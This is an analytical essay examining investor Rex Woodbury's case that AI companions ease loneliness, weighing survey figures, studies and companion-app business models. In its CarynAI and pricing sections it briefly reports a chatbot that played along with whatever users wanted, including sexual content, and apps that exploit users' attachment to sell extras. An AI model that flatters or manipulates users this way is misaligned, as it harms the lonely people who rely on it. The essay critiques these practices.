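# Rex Woodbury on AI companions, loneliness and human relationships with chatbots

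## Who Rex Woodbury is and how he came to write about loneliness

Rex Woodbury is an American venture investor who writes *Digital Native*, a weekly newsletter about how people and technology shape each other. In essays between 2021 and 2025, he argued that loneliness is widespread in the United States, that many people will turn to chatbots for some of the company they lack, and that this is on balance good. He grew up in Tucson, Arizona, studied economics at Dartmouth, and worked at Goldman Sachs and the private equity firm TPG before going to business school at Stanford. He then joined Index Ventures, a large venture capital firm, and in late 2023 started his own firm, Daybreak, whose first fund of $33 million backs companies at or near their founding.

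Woodbury started the newsletter at Stanford. In an interview for Knight-Hennessy Scholars' *Venture capital through an anthropological lens*, he recalled that people looked at his private equity résumé and steered him towards more private equity, so he began publishing his ideas every week to show that he could spot young companies. He also said that he would "rather be wrong but have a point of view", and called himself a techno-optimist, which he thinks an investor in start-ups has to be. His pieces are quick, confident and full of statistics, and as an investor he has a professional interest in new habits. When he announced his fund in Digital Native's *Daybreak*, he listed increased loneliness among the changes that create openings for start-ups.

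An AI companion is a chatbot that a company designs, or a person uses, for friendship, romance or emotional support. Replika, the one Woodbury writes about most, is an app where users choose a companion's looks and character and talk with it as a friend or romantic partner. Character.AI offers many characters to chat with, many of them written by other users. Woodbury mentions it mainly for one of these, a bot called "Psychologist".

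*Loneliness in America* (Weissbourd, Batanova and colleagues, 2021) describes loneliness as the feeling people have when they perceive a gap between the relationships they want and the ones they have, so how many friends someone has does not determine whether they are lonely. Social isolation means having few contacts with other people, whether or not one minds. *What is Causing Our Epidemic of Loneliness* (Ross, 2024) gives the example of a lonely person who had plenty of family around but did not feel appreciated by them. Woodbury tends to put statistics about both loneliness and isolation under the heading of a loneliness epidemic. The difference matters a good deal for his subject because a chatbot might ease loneliness without reducing social isolation.

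He developed the argument over several years. Digital Native's *Digital Kinship* came out in April 2021, while he was at Index and before ChatGPT. *AI Chatbots and Our Loneliness Epidemic* followed in May 2023, and the full defence, *AI Friends Are a Good Thing, Actually*, in April 2025. That December, in *Grading Our 2025 Predictions*, he gave himself an A+ for predicting that AI therapists would improve mental health and a C+ for predicting that digital clones, chatbots trained to speak as a particular real person, would catch on. He had made no prediction specifically about AI friends.

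### *Digital Kinship*

Woodbury warned readers that many of the thoughts in the 2021 essay were "disjointed and half-baked". The pandemic had closed schools, cafés, bars and gyms, the "third places" where people gather outside home and work, but Woodbury thought this only sped up an older decline. Gallup had just reported that church membership in the United States had dropped below 50%. The number of community arts and recreation centres fell by 18% between 2008 and 2015, and the share of households with a single person rose from 13% in 1970 to 28% in 2012. Drawing on the columnist David Brooks, he writes that people lived in tribes, then in big farm families, then in the nuclear family of the 1950s, and that from the 1960s onward American culture came to prize self-reliance over all of these. Woodbury expected a return to community, driven by the internet.

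He saw this happening in three ways, and the one relevant to chatbots is paid intimacy with online creators. His main example is OnlyFans, a subscription site with almost entirely adult content and $400 million in revenue in 2020. One performer had told *The New York Times* that pornography is free elsewhere and that her customers wanted to get to know somebody: "I'm like their online girlfriend." Woodbury noticed how the site manufactures this intimacy, for instance with locked messages that look personal but go out to many subscribers at once. He found milder versions all over the internet, in streamers who chat, eat or even sleep on camera for an audience. A teenage girl told him that she considered the YouTube creator Emma Chamberlain a closer friend than most of those she knew in person. The usual term for this is a parasocial relationship, a one-sided bond with someone who does not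 know that the other person exists.

In the same short passage, Woodbury discusses LovePlus, a Japanese game that gives players a digital girlfriend. The players know she is virtual, but many say her support and affection feel real. They can adjust her moods and personality, and she "can never, ever leave them". Woodbury thinks OnlyFans builds on the same desires, because men who pay for intimacy don't face rejection. The LovePlus girlfriend is the only companion in the essay with no human being behind her.

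The other two responses are more ordinary. Woodbury thought that people online were losing interest in status and looking for belonging. He pointed to the audio app Clubhouse, to games like Roblox where players mostly hang out, and to the Chinese video site Bilibili, where newcomers had to pass a 100-question test before joining a community. He also expected investing, online courses and mental health care to become organised around groups. He concluded that "kinship will go digital", with friendships increasingly existing online over the next generation.

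Woodbury reuses much of this material when he writes about chatbots. His 2023 essay opens with CarynAI, a voice chatbot that an influencer had trained on her own videos and rented out by the minute, and returns to the vanished third places and LovePlus. CarynAI combines the two halves of the 2021 passage, since fans pay for a creator's attention, as on OnlyFans, and the creator need not be there, as in LovePlus. In 2025 Woodbury repeats the LovePlus quotation almost whole and mentions the sleeping streamers again, this time as evidence that strange things become normal. He also uses online friendship, which he had earlier made a prediction about, as a precedent. He writes that a best friend one has never met would have seemed dystopian in the 1990s, and that people may come to accept AI friends in the same way.

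But Woodbury has dropped the swing back to community from his account. In 2021 he expected lonely people to find each other on the internet. By 2025 he conceded that technology was "at least partly (perhaps largely) responsible" for the loss of close friends. He still proposes technology as the remedy, though his explanation of the cause has changed a lot.

### Where the loneliness figures come from

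Woodbury's argument depends on loneliness being common, and each essay relies on a survey or two. In the 2021 essay, he writes that 46% of Americans "always or sometimes" feel alone. The figure comes from the health insurer Cigna (2018), for which the pollster Ipsos questioned more than 20,000 adults online that February. Woodbury reports it accurately and notes that it predates the pandemic. He could have used a higher number, because Cigna repeated the survey in 2019 and got 52%. But "sometimes" includes people who feel alone only now and then, such as after moving to a new city or on a slow Sunday.

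The 2023 essay's figure of 79% for Gen Z has a similar but less obvious weakness. It comes from Cigna's *Loneliness and the Workplace* (2020), an online survey of 10,441 adults in July and August 2019, so it also predates the pandemic. Gen Z here means people aged 18 to 22. Cigna's fact sheet (2020) gave 71% for millennials and half for baby boomers. Woodbury writes that 79% of Gen Z "report being lonely", but Cigna classified people as lonely based on a score. Respondents said how often 20 statements applied to them, and Cigna turned their answers into a score between 20 and 80, counting anyone with 43 or more as lonely. The average score was 45.7, so the average American adult was lonely by this standard.

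Eleven of the scale's statements describe lonely feelings and nine describe sociable ones, and under the usual scoring each answer earns one to four points. Someone who "rarely" has any of the lonely feelings and "sometimes" has each of the sociable ones scores 40. If three of those answers were one step lonelier, that person would score 43 and count as lonely. This doesn't rule out a real gap between generations, and a later Cigna survey, *Loneliness epidemic persists*, again found that 79% of people aged 18 to 24 counted as lonely, against 41% of those aged 66 and over. But Woodbury also says that younger generations have grown "lonelier and lonelier" since 2000, which a comparison of age groups in a single year can't establish.

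In his 2025 essay, Woodbury cites a finding that 61% of people aged 18 to 25 are "seriously lonely". This is a different figure from the 61% of all adults whom Cigna classed as lonely in 2019, which he cited in 2023. It is also the only one of his four main figures that researchers collected during the pandemic. Weissbourd and colleagues, at Harvard, surveyed 935 adults in late October 2020 through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They asked about the previous four weeks and counted those who had felt lonely "frequently" or "almost all the time or all the time". That is a much stricter test than Cigna's, so 61% is an alarming result. However, the researchers called their data preliminary, and even after weighting, their sample had too many educated and working-age people.

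Harvard researchers on the same project repeated the survey in May 2024 with the polling company YouGov. Ross reports that 21% of adults were seriously lonely, as were 24% of those aged 18 to 29. The two surveys used different age bands and panels, so one can't attribute the whole drop to the end of the pandemic. But the newer figure was public six months before Woodbury's essay, and it is less than half the one he used. Milena Batanova, who worked on both surveys, has written on the *Loneliness in America* project's site that no consistent data point to a rising trend in loneliness, though she sees other reasons for concern.

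Woodbury's claim that 25% of Americans "don't have a single person they can confide in" is the oldest of the four and the most disputed. He credits the *American Sociological Review*, which published *Social Isolation in America* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Brashears, 2006). *Social Isolation in America* reported on 1,467 face-to-face interviews from the 2004 General Social Survey, a long-running national study. Interviewers asked people to name those with whom they had discussed important matters over the last six months. In 2004, 24.6% named nobody, up from 10% in 1985. The researchers warned at the time that they might be overstating the number of isolated people. The figure was 21 years old when Woodbury cited it in the present tense, and it measures whom people had talked to, which isn't quite the same as whom they could talk to.

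Then Fischer (2009), in *The 2004 GSS Finding of Shrunken Social Networks*, argued that the result was almost certainly an artifact. After he raised the matter, the survey's staff found 41 interviews that they had wrongly coded as naming no one, which brought the weighted figure down to 22.6%. His other evidence is more damaging:

- In 2002 the same survey had asked how many friends and relatives people felt close enough to for discussing personal or important problems. Only 5% had none, although the question left out colleagues and family at home.
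- Of those who named nobody in 2004, 80% also said that they kept in touch with at least three friends or relatives.
- When McPherson re-interviewed 839 of the 2004 respondents in 2006, their answers looked more like those from 1985 than like their own two years earlier.

Fischer suspected that the question came too late in a tiring interview, just after a long set of questions about membership in organisations. McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Brashears (2009), in *Models and Marginals*, replied that it was extremely unlikely there had been no trend. Fischer seems to have the stronger argument about the level, if not the trend.

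However, a source that Woodbury could have used instead makes this less clear. The Survey Center on American Life's *Men's Social Circles are Shrinking* (2021) mentions a 2020 national survey in which nearly one in five Americans had talked to nobody about an important personal matter in six months. 2020 was a pandemic year, but the survey's figure is much closer to 25% than to 5%.

The Survey Center's May 2021 poll is almost certainly the source of Woodbury's claims about friendship. He writes that over 30 years the share of people with at most one close friend nearly tripled to 20%, while the share with ten or more fell from 40% to 15%. The Week's *Men are rapidly losing their close friends, poll finds* (2021) shows that the second pair of numbers is for men only. For all adults the fall was from 33% to 13%, according to Daily Citizen's *Survey Finds Americans Increasingly Report Having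 No Close Friends*. The 20% is probably for men too, since 15% of men had no close friends, compared with 12% of all adults, and another 5% of men with exactly one would make 20%. Women also lost friends, so the mistake doesn't change the direction of the trend, but it makes the loss look larger than it was. The poll supports Woodbury's decision to group people with one close friend and people with none, since it found that Americans with a single close friend were no less lonely than those without any.

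The best current measure is probably Pew Research Center's *Men, Women and Social Connections* (2025), in which 16% of Americans said they felt lonely or isolated all or most of the time. Men and women gave roughly the same answer, and men did not report fewer close friends than women. Cigna's parent company still found that most Americans were lonely in May and June 2024, at 57% of more than 7,500 adults surveyed, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *More than half of Americans are lonely, survey shows*. Most of the gap between 16% and 57% is presumably due to the surveys using different thresholds for loneliness.

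The lower number may be enough for Woodbury's argument, since 16% of American adults is roughly 40 million people. But they are a much smaller and worse-off group than the 79% of Gen Z in his 2023 essay, most of whom may well have friends and feel lonely some of the time. An AI companion could help the two groups in quite different ways, or help one more than the other.

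## His argument that AI friends fill a gap

Woodbury's April 2025 essay in Digital Native opens with Paloma, a girl he texted in middle school, when he had few friends. They texted from morning to night, about her maths exam or his track practice, but never interacted at the school they both attended. He thinks of her when he thinks of AI companions. Woodbury grants that she was a real person, but writes that to him she "effectively existed in the ether".

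The essay isn't a formal argument, but it comes down to roughly six steps:

1. Many people have no close friends, or too few.
2. Offline remedies are worth pursuing, but nobody is going to roll technology back, so people should use it for companionship too.
3. People bond with almost anything that responds to them.
4. New technologies often seem dystopian at first and later become ordinary, as online friendship did.
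5. AI companions can fill the gaps in people's social lives without displacing other people.
6. A companion that makes someone feel noticed, cared for or soothed is therefore a net good.

The argument depends mostly on the fifth step. If companions do push other people out, the earlier steps only explain how the damage would spread, since lonely users would grow attached to their chatbots and gradually stop finding this odd.

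Even the more cautious surveys find that many people are lonely, so some version of the first step in Woodbury's argument holds. It is less clear that the people without friends are the ones using AI companions. Gallup and the Boston Children's Digital Wellness Lab surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, as Gault reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, and 33% had used AI as a companion. Even if everyone without such a friendship had used AI as a companion, nearly four in five of the companion users would still have had a strong in-person friendship.

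Woodbury could answer that someone with good friends may still have nobody to talk to at a given moment. He quotes a TikTok video whose maker confides in an AI at 3 a.m. to avoid bothering anyone. But this is a different kind of gap, because the person in the video seems to have friends and is choosing not to wake them.

Woodbury supports walkable cities, in-person meet-ups and the return of third places, but he also says that "the genie isn't going back in the bottle". This is probably right about technology in general, but it doesn't settle which products companies should build or how. It's more a reason to prepare for AI companions than to welcome them. His better argument is that the realistic alternative for many users is no company at all: "I'd take an attentive, kind digital friend over social isolation any day."

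### Furbies, pets and Paloma

Woodbury gives many examples of people bonding with machines. Players grew attached to Tamagotchis, the digital pets of the 1990s, and children cried when someone took away their Furby, a talking toy. Soldiers named the robots they used to disarm bombs, and a few held funerals for them. Older people missed Jibo, a small household robot, when it was off.

These examples show that attachment comes easily, which makes it weak evidence of any benefit. A soldier can hold a funeral for a robot and be just as lonely afterwards. Woodbury cites Japanese research in which robot pets made older people less lonely. But De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, note that meta-analyses, which pool results from many studies, found no significant reduction in loneliness from robot pets or animal therapy, although some studies of older adults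 were more promising.

Woodbury replies that a chatbot, unlike a pet or a Furby, can hold a conversation. De Freitas and colleagues tested whether talking to one reduces loneliness. In April 2023 they recruited 601 people online and randomly assigned them to spend 15 minutes chatting with a chatbot, chatting with another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Average loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 in the chatbot group, and from 38.4 to 31.3 among those who chatted with a person. YouTube made no significant difference, and doing nothing made people lonelier.

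Because the researchers randomly assigned people to activities, this is good evidence that the conversation itself caused the relief, at least for 15 minutes. They excluded about half the recruits, mostly for misreading a question about the survey, but the results held when they included these people. In a separate experiment, a companion kept reducing loneliness over a week.

The 15-minute experiment can't show that a chatbot is as good as a friend, though, because its human partners were strangers. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) also suggests that people may offer something chatbots can't, because knowing one person can lead to support from others.

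Woodbury also compares AIs with pets, and cites a survey in which 95% of people said they talk to their pets as if they were human. He suggests that pets offer only physical intimacy and AIs only verbal intimacy. He thinks humans, who offer both, should stay "front and center", but that pets and AIs can each supply part of that intimacy.

This division is neat, but it weakens his argument. A dog does little of what a friend does, so owning one leaves most of the need for friends. A chatbot offers conversation, which is a large part of most friendships and was nearly the whole of his friendship with Paloma. So on Woodbury's own account, a chatbot competes with friends more directly than a pet does. He could reply that a chatbot can also prompt people to reconnect with each other, which a pet can't do on purpose. One companion he imagines reminds its user to send a birthday card to a grandmother,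 and another points out that the user was rude to a friend whose mother is dying.

The comparison with online friendship has a different weakness, since a practice can become normal without being good. Constant phone use became normal too, and Woodbury blames phones for much of the decline in friendship. His argument is stronger if he only means that disgust isn't evidence of harm. In the 15-minute experiment, people about to chat with a bot overestimated how lonely they would feel afterwards. Their average prediction was 43.6 on a 100-point scale, and the actual average was 34.5. But people overestimated their loneliness after using YouTube by almost as much, so the result may have little to do with chatbots in particular.

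The precedent may also be less encouraging than Woodbury thinks. In the Gallup survey, young people with strong in-person friendships felt lonely less often, but Gault reports that the quality of online-only friendships made no comparable difference.

Besides, Paloma was a person, as online friends are. She could have lost interest in Woodbury's track practice, told him something he didn't want to hear, or walked up to him in the corridor one day. She presumably got something out of the friendship too, since it gave her someone to text. If he'd had a chatbot instead, both children might have been lonely.

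Woodbury answers that AI gives an "illusion of care", which is sometimes enough. He may be right about short-term relief. In another group in the same experiment, the chatbot posed as a human. The 32 participants who believed it felt only slightly more relief than people who knew they were talking to a machine, though that is a small sample. Such relief doesn't replace what Paloma got from the friendship, or what the friendship might have become.

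### Supplement or substitute

In May 2023 Woodbury was more worried. He wrote in Digital Native that he feared chatbots would "crowd out offline friendship in the same way that social media has". He added that they might replace real relationships and leave people feeling "more alone than ever".

By 2025 Woodbury no longer says he is afraid that AI friends will replace human connection. He writes instead that they "shouldn't replace human connection" and that, "when done right", they can and should supplement it. The essay doesn't explain what reassured him, or show that companions work as he says they should. Its main new evidence is a trial of a therapy bot, which doesn't establish whether people with AI friends see less of their human ones.

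Companion use is a supplement if it increases a person's human contact or leaves it unchanged, and a substitute if it replaces human contact the person would otherwise have had. Telling the two apart requires knowing what would have happened without the chatbot, which no one can observe directly.

Woodbury's strongest case is older people who live alone and see almost nobody, because they have little human contact for an AI companion to displace. He writes that one in four Americans over 65 is socially isolated, and imagines companions that remember the names of relatives and prompt people to take their medicine. But the case still depends on what other people do. If a daughter rings her mother less often because she knows her mother has something to talk to, the companion has replaced some of her human contact, even though the mother hasn't changed her own behaviour.

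The case of an anxious teenager with classmates nearby is harder to judge. Woodbury notes that many reviewers of Tolan, an app that offers "alien friends" to chat with, are autistic, neurodivergent or socially anxious. For some of them, a companion may be useful practice. A teenager who rehearses a conversation in the app and then has it at school is using the app to supplement human contact. But loneliness also helps push people to approach each other. If the app relieves enough of that discomfort, the teenager may never try to make friends, and nobody, including the teenager, would notice the friendships that were missed. Woodbury was roughly in this position himself, and his digital friend happened to be a girl at his own school.

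In the third case, an adult with several friends gradually stops calling them because the companion is easier. The companion is plainly a substitute for those friends, but it may never feel like one. It fills a real gap on any given evening while widening that gap a little each month.

Woodbury asks whether technology is replacing intimacy or whether the intimacy was never there to begin with, but for this person the answer changes over time. Rosanna Ramos, a Replika user whom he quotes from *The Cut*, may be an example. She had a long-distance boyfriend, yet said that her other relationships "pale in comparison" with her chatbot. She liked that it came without a human partner's baggage, family and friends.

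### What the longer studies found

Short experiments can't show which of these cases is typical, because displacement takes time. The largest body of evidence on people who already use companions comes from Zhang, Zhao and colleagues at Stanford. For *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025), they surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, 237 of whom also donated their chats, totaling 464,687 messages. Only 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using the site, but 51% described their chatbot with words like "friend" or "partner".

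People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use the site mainly for companionship, as Woodbury would expect. However, people who used it this way had lower well-being than other users, and the difference was larger among heavier users. If companions filled the gap, the link between having few friends and being unhappy should have been weaker among companionship users than among other users. Zhang and colleagues looked for this and found no sign of it.

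This is awkward for Woodbury, but a survey taken at one moment can't show cause. Unhappy people may be more likely to seek out AI companions, and the isolated people who do so may have been the unhappiest to begin with, which could hide a real benefit. In Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), Diyi Yang, who leads the lab, says that in many cases people "actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". Her claim goes beyond the survey, which measured loneliness only once, as one of six parts of well-being. In the Gallup survey, young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but Gallup said it couldn't tell which came first, or whether AI companionship supplements or replaces human relationships.

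Following people over time gives somewhat better evidence. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those more engaged with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with other people in person and had lower well-being, even after the researchers accounted for well-being at the start.

The researchers conclude that reduced in-person contact mainly explains the link between chatbot use and lower well-being, but they estimate that it accounts for only a quarter to a third of that link. They measured in-person time only at the second survey, so it could have been low all along, and 63% of the original participants had dropped out. The follow-up is equally consistent with the adult who stops calling friends and with someone who already had few friends.

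Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, a page on an app maker's website, summarises another 12-month study, of more than 2,000 adults. Heavier use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness, and lonelier people turned to chatbots more. Each may cause the other, which would be a worrying loop, but prediction isn't proof of cause.

Randomised trials are better at showing cause, but the two longer ones here tested ChatGPT rather than a companion app. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers, from OpenAI and MIT, randomly assigned people to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. On average, participants ended up slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Since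 everyone used a chatbot, either change could have come from something else, such as the season.

The trial's best-known result is that people who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how long to talk, so this is only a correlation, even though the trial was randomised. The random assignment supports a narrower finding. For the same amount of use, people the researchers told to discuss personal matters ended up slightly lonelier than those who could discuss anything, although this difference faded among heavier users. The paper is dated 25 March 2025, only weeks before Woodbury's essay, which doesn't mention it.

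The most direct evidence that AI displaces human contact comes from an experiment in which people stopped using it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or, in the control group, one day. The two-week group ended up less lonely than the control group, though the effect was small, at about a tenth of a standard deviation. They also saw people in person more often, and were still less lonely two weeks after the experiment ended. More people dropped out of the control group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), but the result held when the researchers adjusted for this.

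This is surprising because 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. Some replaced it by asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. So a chatbot can apparently displace human contact even when nobody thinks of it as a friend, and Woodbury's condition that companions be "done right" may be harder to meet than he assumes.

However, the trial doesn't show what would happen to people who gave up a companion app, and its results probably apply least to isolated older people. Someone who stops asking ChatGPT for recipes benefits by asking a sister instead, but a person with nobody to ask might just have less conversation for two weeks.

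This also affects Woodbury's conclusion that the comfort a companion gives makes it a "net positive". Feeling noticed and soothed is a benefit, but to call it a net benefit he would have to subtract whatever human contact the companion displaced, and he doesn't try to. The older person may lose almost no contact, but the teenager and the adult with friends could lose a lot, and they seem closer to the typical young user in the Gallup survey. Woodbury ends by saying that the truly dystopian thing is to laugh at people who talk to chatbots when we never meant to talk to those people ourselves. That is a fair rebuke to some critics, but it applies only when nobody else would have talked to the user.

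## Loneliness as a market

A companion's effect on its user's friendships may depend on how its maker earns money. In his April 2025 essay in Digital Native, Woodbury predicts a "companion economy" growing alongside the market for AI agents that do office work. Friendship is the most obvious use, and relationship coaching is another, since many of his friends already use ChatGPT for it. He wonders whether Disney or Nintendo will license their characters as companions, and thinks a voice companion trained on family photos and stories could suit older people. He also lists therapy and children's toys.

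Woodbury is most personal when he writes about grief. The start-up HereAfter offers chatbots that imitate dead relatives, and he imagines asking his father for advice after his father's death and hearing the answer in his father's voice. He calls this complicated and maybe a little dystopian, but compelling.

Woodbury expects most of the money to come from users, through subscriptions or free apps with paid extras. Employers might pay for an AI career coach because it costs less than replacing staff who leave. Health insurers might pay for an AI version of Solace, whose human advocates help patients deal with things like a new cancer diagnosis. Medicare can cover Solace's fees. He also sees openings for start-ups to sell companion makers long-term memory that works across devices, tools for adjusting a companion's voice and tone, or software that lets several companions talk to each other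 believably.

Earlier that year, in Digital Native's *Techno-Optimism and Horizon Expansion*, Woodbury gave a formula for good AI businesses: use AI to help more people afford an expensive service that depends on human labor. Career coaching and patient advocacy fit this well. Friendship doesn't, because most people get it free and a companion company has to charge for it. Woodbury admits that paying for it may feel "a little icky", but he thinks people will get used to it.

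### What happened to CarynAI

CarynAI, the voice chatbot from Woodbury's 2023 essay, was an early test of whether people would pay for an AI companion. The influencer Caryn Marjorie charged $1 a minute for it, and about 1,000 testers spent $71,610 in the first week, an average of roughly 72 minutes each. She hoped to make $5 million a month. If each customer bought 72 minutes a month, she would need about 70,000 customers, or 4% of her 1.8 million Snapchat followers.

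But the testers used up their 72 minutes in a week. In *A 23-year-old Snapchat influencer used OpenAI's technology*, Sternlicht (2023) reports that the forecast assumed only 20,000 regular subscribers, which works out at $250 each per month. Woodbury joked in Digital Native that the makers didn't seem worried about saturating her fan base. They needed only about 1% of her fans, but each had to keep talking for more than four hours every month, close to the testers' pace in the first week.

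The bot's maker, Forever Voices, had no firm plan for people who talked to it too much. Its chief executive, John Meyer, told Sternlicht that at two hours a day the company "might" start training the bot to slow down. A customer who talked that much would pay about $3,600 a month, as much as 14 of the subscribers in the forecast combined.

Days after the launch, Marjorie's business manager said that 8,000 people had paid for conversations in 48 hours (Sternlicht, 2023, *The $1-a-minute 'virtual girlfriend' bot has seen a surge in users*). Marjorie also received death threats, and her team said that the bot was far more sexual than they had expected. The bot stopped working on 23 October 2023. 404 Media's *Users Can't Speak to Viral AI Girlfriend CarynAI* reports that this was shortly after Meyer was arrested for allegedly trying to set fire to his own apartment. Marjorie said he was recovering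 from a mental health crisis, and she cut ties with the company.

Marjorie sold the rights to another start-up, BanterAI, which made the bot friendlier and less romantic. The Conversation's *An influencer's AI clone started offering fans mind-blowing sexual experiences* describes how users still became sexually aggressive. The bot's replies disturbed her more, because it played along with whatever users wanted. She closed it in early 2024, feeling she had lost control of her persona, and now warns other influencers about the technology.

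The first shutdown was mostly bad luck, so it is little evidence about the market. The second is better evidence, because Marjorie attributed it to what the bot said to customers, not to a shortage of them. The customers had no say in either shutdown. CarynAI's users lost their girlfriend twice within months, whereas players of LovePlus liked having one who could never leave.

### Digital clones and grief bots

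In Digital Native's *25 Predictions for 2025*, published in January 2025, Woodbury still expected talking to an AI copy of a real person to become mainstream, as a cheaper way to reach celebrities and experts. He had already made a clone of himself with Delphi, a company that builds them from a person's writing and interviews. Fast Company's *Meet Delphi, an AI startup that lets experts turn themselves into chatbots* (2025) lists Arnold Schwarzenegger among the people with one. Delphi's chief executive, Dara Ladjevardian, says the company tries to capture how people reason, so that a clone can predict what they would say in new situations. CarynAI had failed to do this, saying things to strangers that Marjorie never would have.

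By December Woodbury thought he had been "a bit early", hence the C+. Delphi had customers but was not yet mainstream. He also mentioned Sentience, a newcomer that had not launched. In March 2026 he called it "one of our Daybreak companies" in Digital Native's *Bicycles for the Mind*. Sentience had raised $6.5 million from investors including Daybreak. The December piece mentions no stake, but it's unclear whether Daybreak had invested by then.

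Woodbury gave Sentience his emails, calendar and messages, and mostly uses it to remember what people told him. It also drafts his replies, and his brother could ask it when Woodbury's flight lands. Unlike CarynAI, it would be of little use to someone who wants company.

Eternos, a grief business, has moved the same way. Its founder started it in 2024 to preserve people's voices and life stories for their families, and its first client, a terminally ill man, spent 25 hours talking to it. But The American Bazaar reports that most of the people interested were not preparing for death, so the founder renamed the company and now sells personal AI. Two companies are a small sample, but in both cases the clone that attracted investors was an assistant.

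### What each way of paying rewards

CarynAI charged a dollar a minute, so the company earned the most from the people who found it hardest to stop talking.

Under a flat subscription, a longer conversation brings in no extra revenue and raises the company's computing costs, so the most profitable customer talks little and never cancels. This removes the reason to drag out chats, but the company still loses money when someone makes new friends and leaves, which gives it a reason to make leaving hard.

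Many companion apps combine a free version with paid extras, which gives their makers a reason to deepen a user's attachment before charging for more. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, describe users who had to pay to unlock a voice message that came with a note saying that sending it "feels a bit intimate". Woodbury noticed much the same trick on OnlyFans in 2021, but he doesn't mention it in 2025 when he recommends that companion apps offer a free version and charge for extras.

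Subscriptions seem to earn very little for the time people spend using the apps. Muldoon and Parke cite an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that companion apps make about three cents per hour of use, compared with $60 for CarynAI. This casts doubt on some market forecasts, including one quoted by Lazarus (2026) in *Eigen raises a seed round from Benchmark*, which put the market at $37 billion in 2025 and $552 billion by 2035. At three cents an hour, $37 billion would require about 150 hours of conversation a year from every person on Earth, so the forecasters are presumably counting much more than companion apps.

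Ark Invest thinks advertising could raise the three cents fivefold. Even then, a company would need an enormous number of hours, so advertising again rewards companies for long conversations. It also rewards them for knowing what users worry about, which users tend to tell a companion.

Woodbury sees this danger. He imagines telling his companion that he has been feeling "kind of blah" and should take vitamins, and the companion recommending AG1, a supplement brand. He asks whether AG1 paid for the mention and whether it outbid a rival. He says it will be "tricky to disentangle companionship from capitalism", but he doesn't suggest a rule, such as requiring companions to disclose who paid.

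Woodbury is more relaxed about licensed characters, although they raise much the same problem. He writes that a child who grows up with a Mickey Mouse companion is more likely to visit Disney World. The companion would be an advertisement even if it never mentioned the park, and children would be less able than Woodbury to recognize it as one.

In December 2025, Woodbury predicted in Digital Native's *26 Predictions for 2026* that ChatGPT would "definitely" run ads, because only 20 million of its 800 million weekly users paid for it. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in the United States, label them and keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers. This is better than the vitamin example, in which the friendly advice is itself the ad and the user can't tell. But ChatGPT is a general assistant, and a companion company under pressure to earn more than three cents an hour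 might be less careful. Muldoon and Parke note that Character.AI's 2023 pitch to investors left open the possibility of brand partnerships and ads inside conversations.

Insurers would pay for a companion that got people to take their medicine or kept them out of hospital, regardless of how long they talked to it. This suits isolated older people, for whom Woodbury's case is strongest. The risk is that insurers pay for chatbots so they can stop paying for nurse visits, and patients lose one of the few people who came to the house.

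For now this is mostly hypothetical. The obstacle, according to the investment firm Chemistry, which Woodbury quotes in Digital Native's *26 Predictions for 2026 (Part II)*, is that the agency running Medicare treats human labour as a necessary part of the cost of care, so it prices AI-only services at zero. Woodbury expects this to change but wasn't convinced it would happen in 2026.

### Do companion apps exploit loneliness?

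Muldoon and Parke think the problem extends beyond any single pricing model. They describe an "engagement-wellbeing paradox", in which companies can profit from prolonging the loneliness they promise to relieve. The companion soothes users enough to keep them coming back, but it can't need anything from them or be changed by their care. Meanwhile, users may lose the habit of dealing with other people. The companies also present loneliness as something to fix with a purchase, which draws attention away from causes like the decline of public services and community life.

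One can reply that charging to meet a need isn't evidence of meeting it badly. Dentists make money from toothache, and therapists who charge by the hour earn more from patients who stay unhappy. Woodbury could add that he also wants more places for people to meet, but that people who are lonely now can't wait for them. Muldoon and Parke themselves accept that the interests of a company and its users partly align, and that the harmful pattern doesn't affect everyone.

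The reply works against the broad claim that selling company to lonely people is exploitation, but less well against the narrower claim about incentives. A therapist with a waiting list loses no income when a patient recovers, because someone else takes the slot. A chatbot can talk to any number of people at once, so the company loses income each time a user recovers and cancels. Therapists also answer to a profession that can punish them for keeping a patient dependent.

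*Cruel companionship* criticises Replika's maker for aiming advertisements at lonely men and people with childhood trauma, but a company whose product helped lonely people would advertise to them too. The locked voice message is harder to excuse, because the app uses the user's attachment to make the sale. However, the article is a work of theory and doesn't measure how common such practices are or how many users end up worse off.

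Another venture investor, Benchmark partner Sarah Tavel, has made a similar complaint. She spent years looking for an AI product that felt like a friend, and told Lazarus that she had met several founders working on this, but that most of their companies "felt like they created more loneliness, not less". She had a reason to criticize them, because she had just invested in a competitor, Eigen, which promises an AI "mutual friend" that brings people together but has not explained how it will work. But she had also wanted to back a company like theirs, and her impression came from looking for one.

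### What Woodbury stands to gain

Woodbury published his defence of AI friends about a month after announcing Daybreak's first fund, which invests $500,000 to $1 million at a time. His newsletter helps him find companies. In Fortune's *Rex Woodbury's Daybreak Ventures unveils $33 million first fund* (2025), Jade Hua, who co-founded the resale company Hoop, says it shows founders what he is thinking about. She came to work with him after he had written about resale for years. An essay that lists opportunities for companion start-ups could attract founders in the same way.

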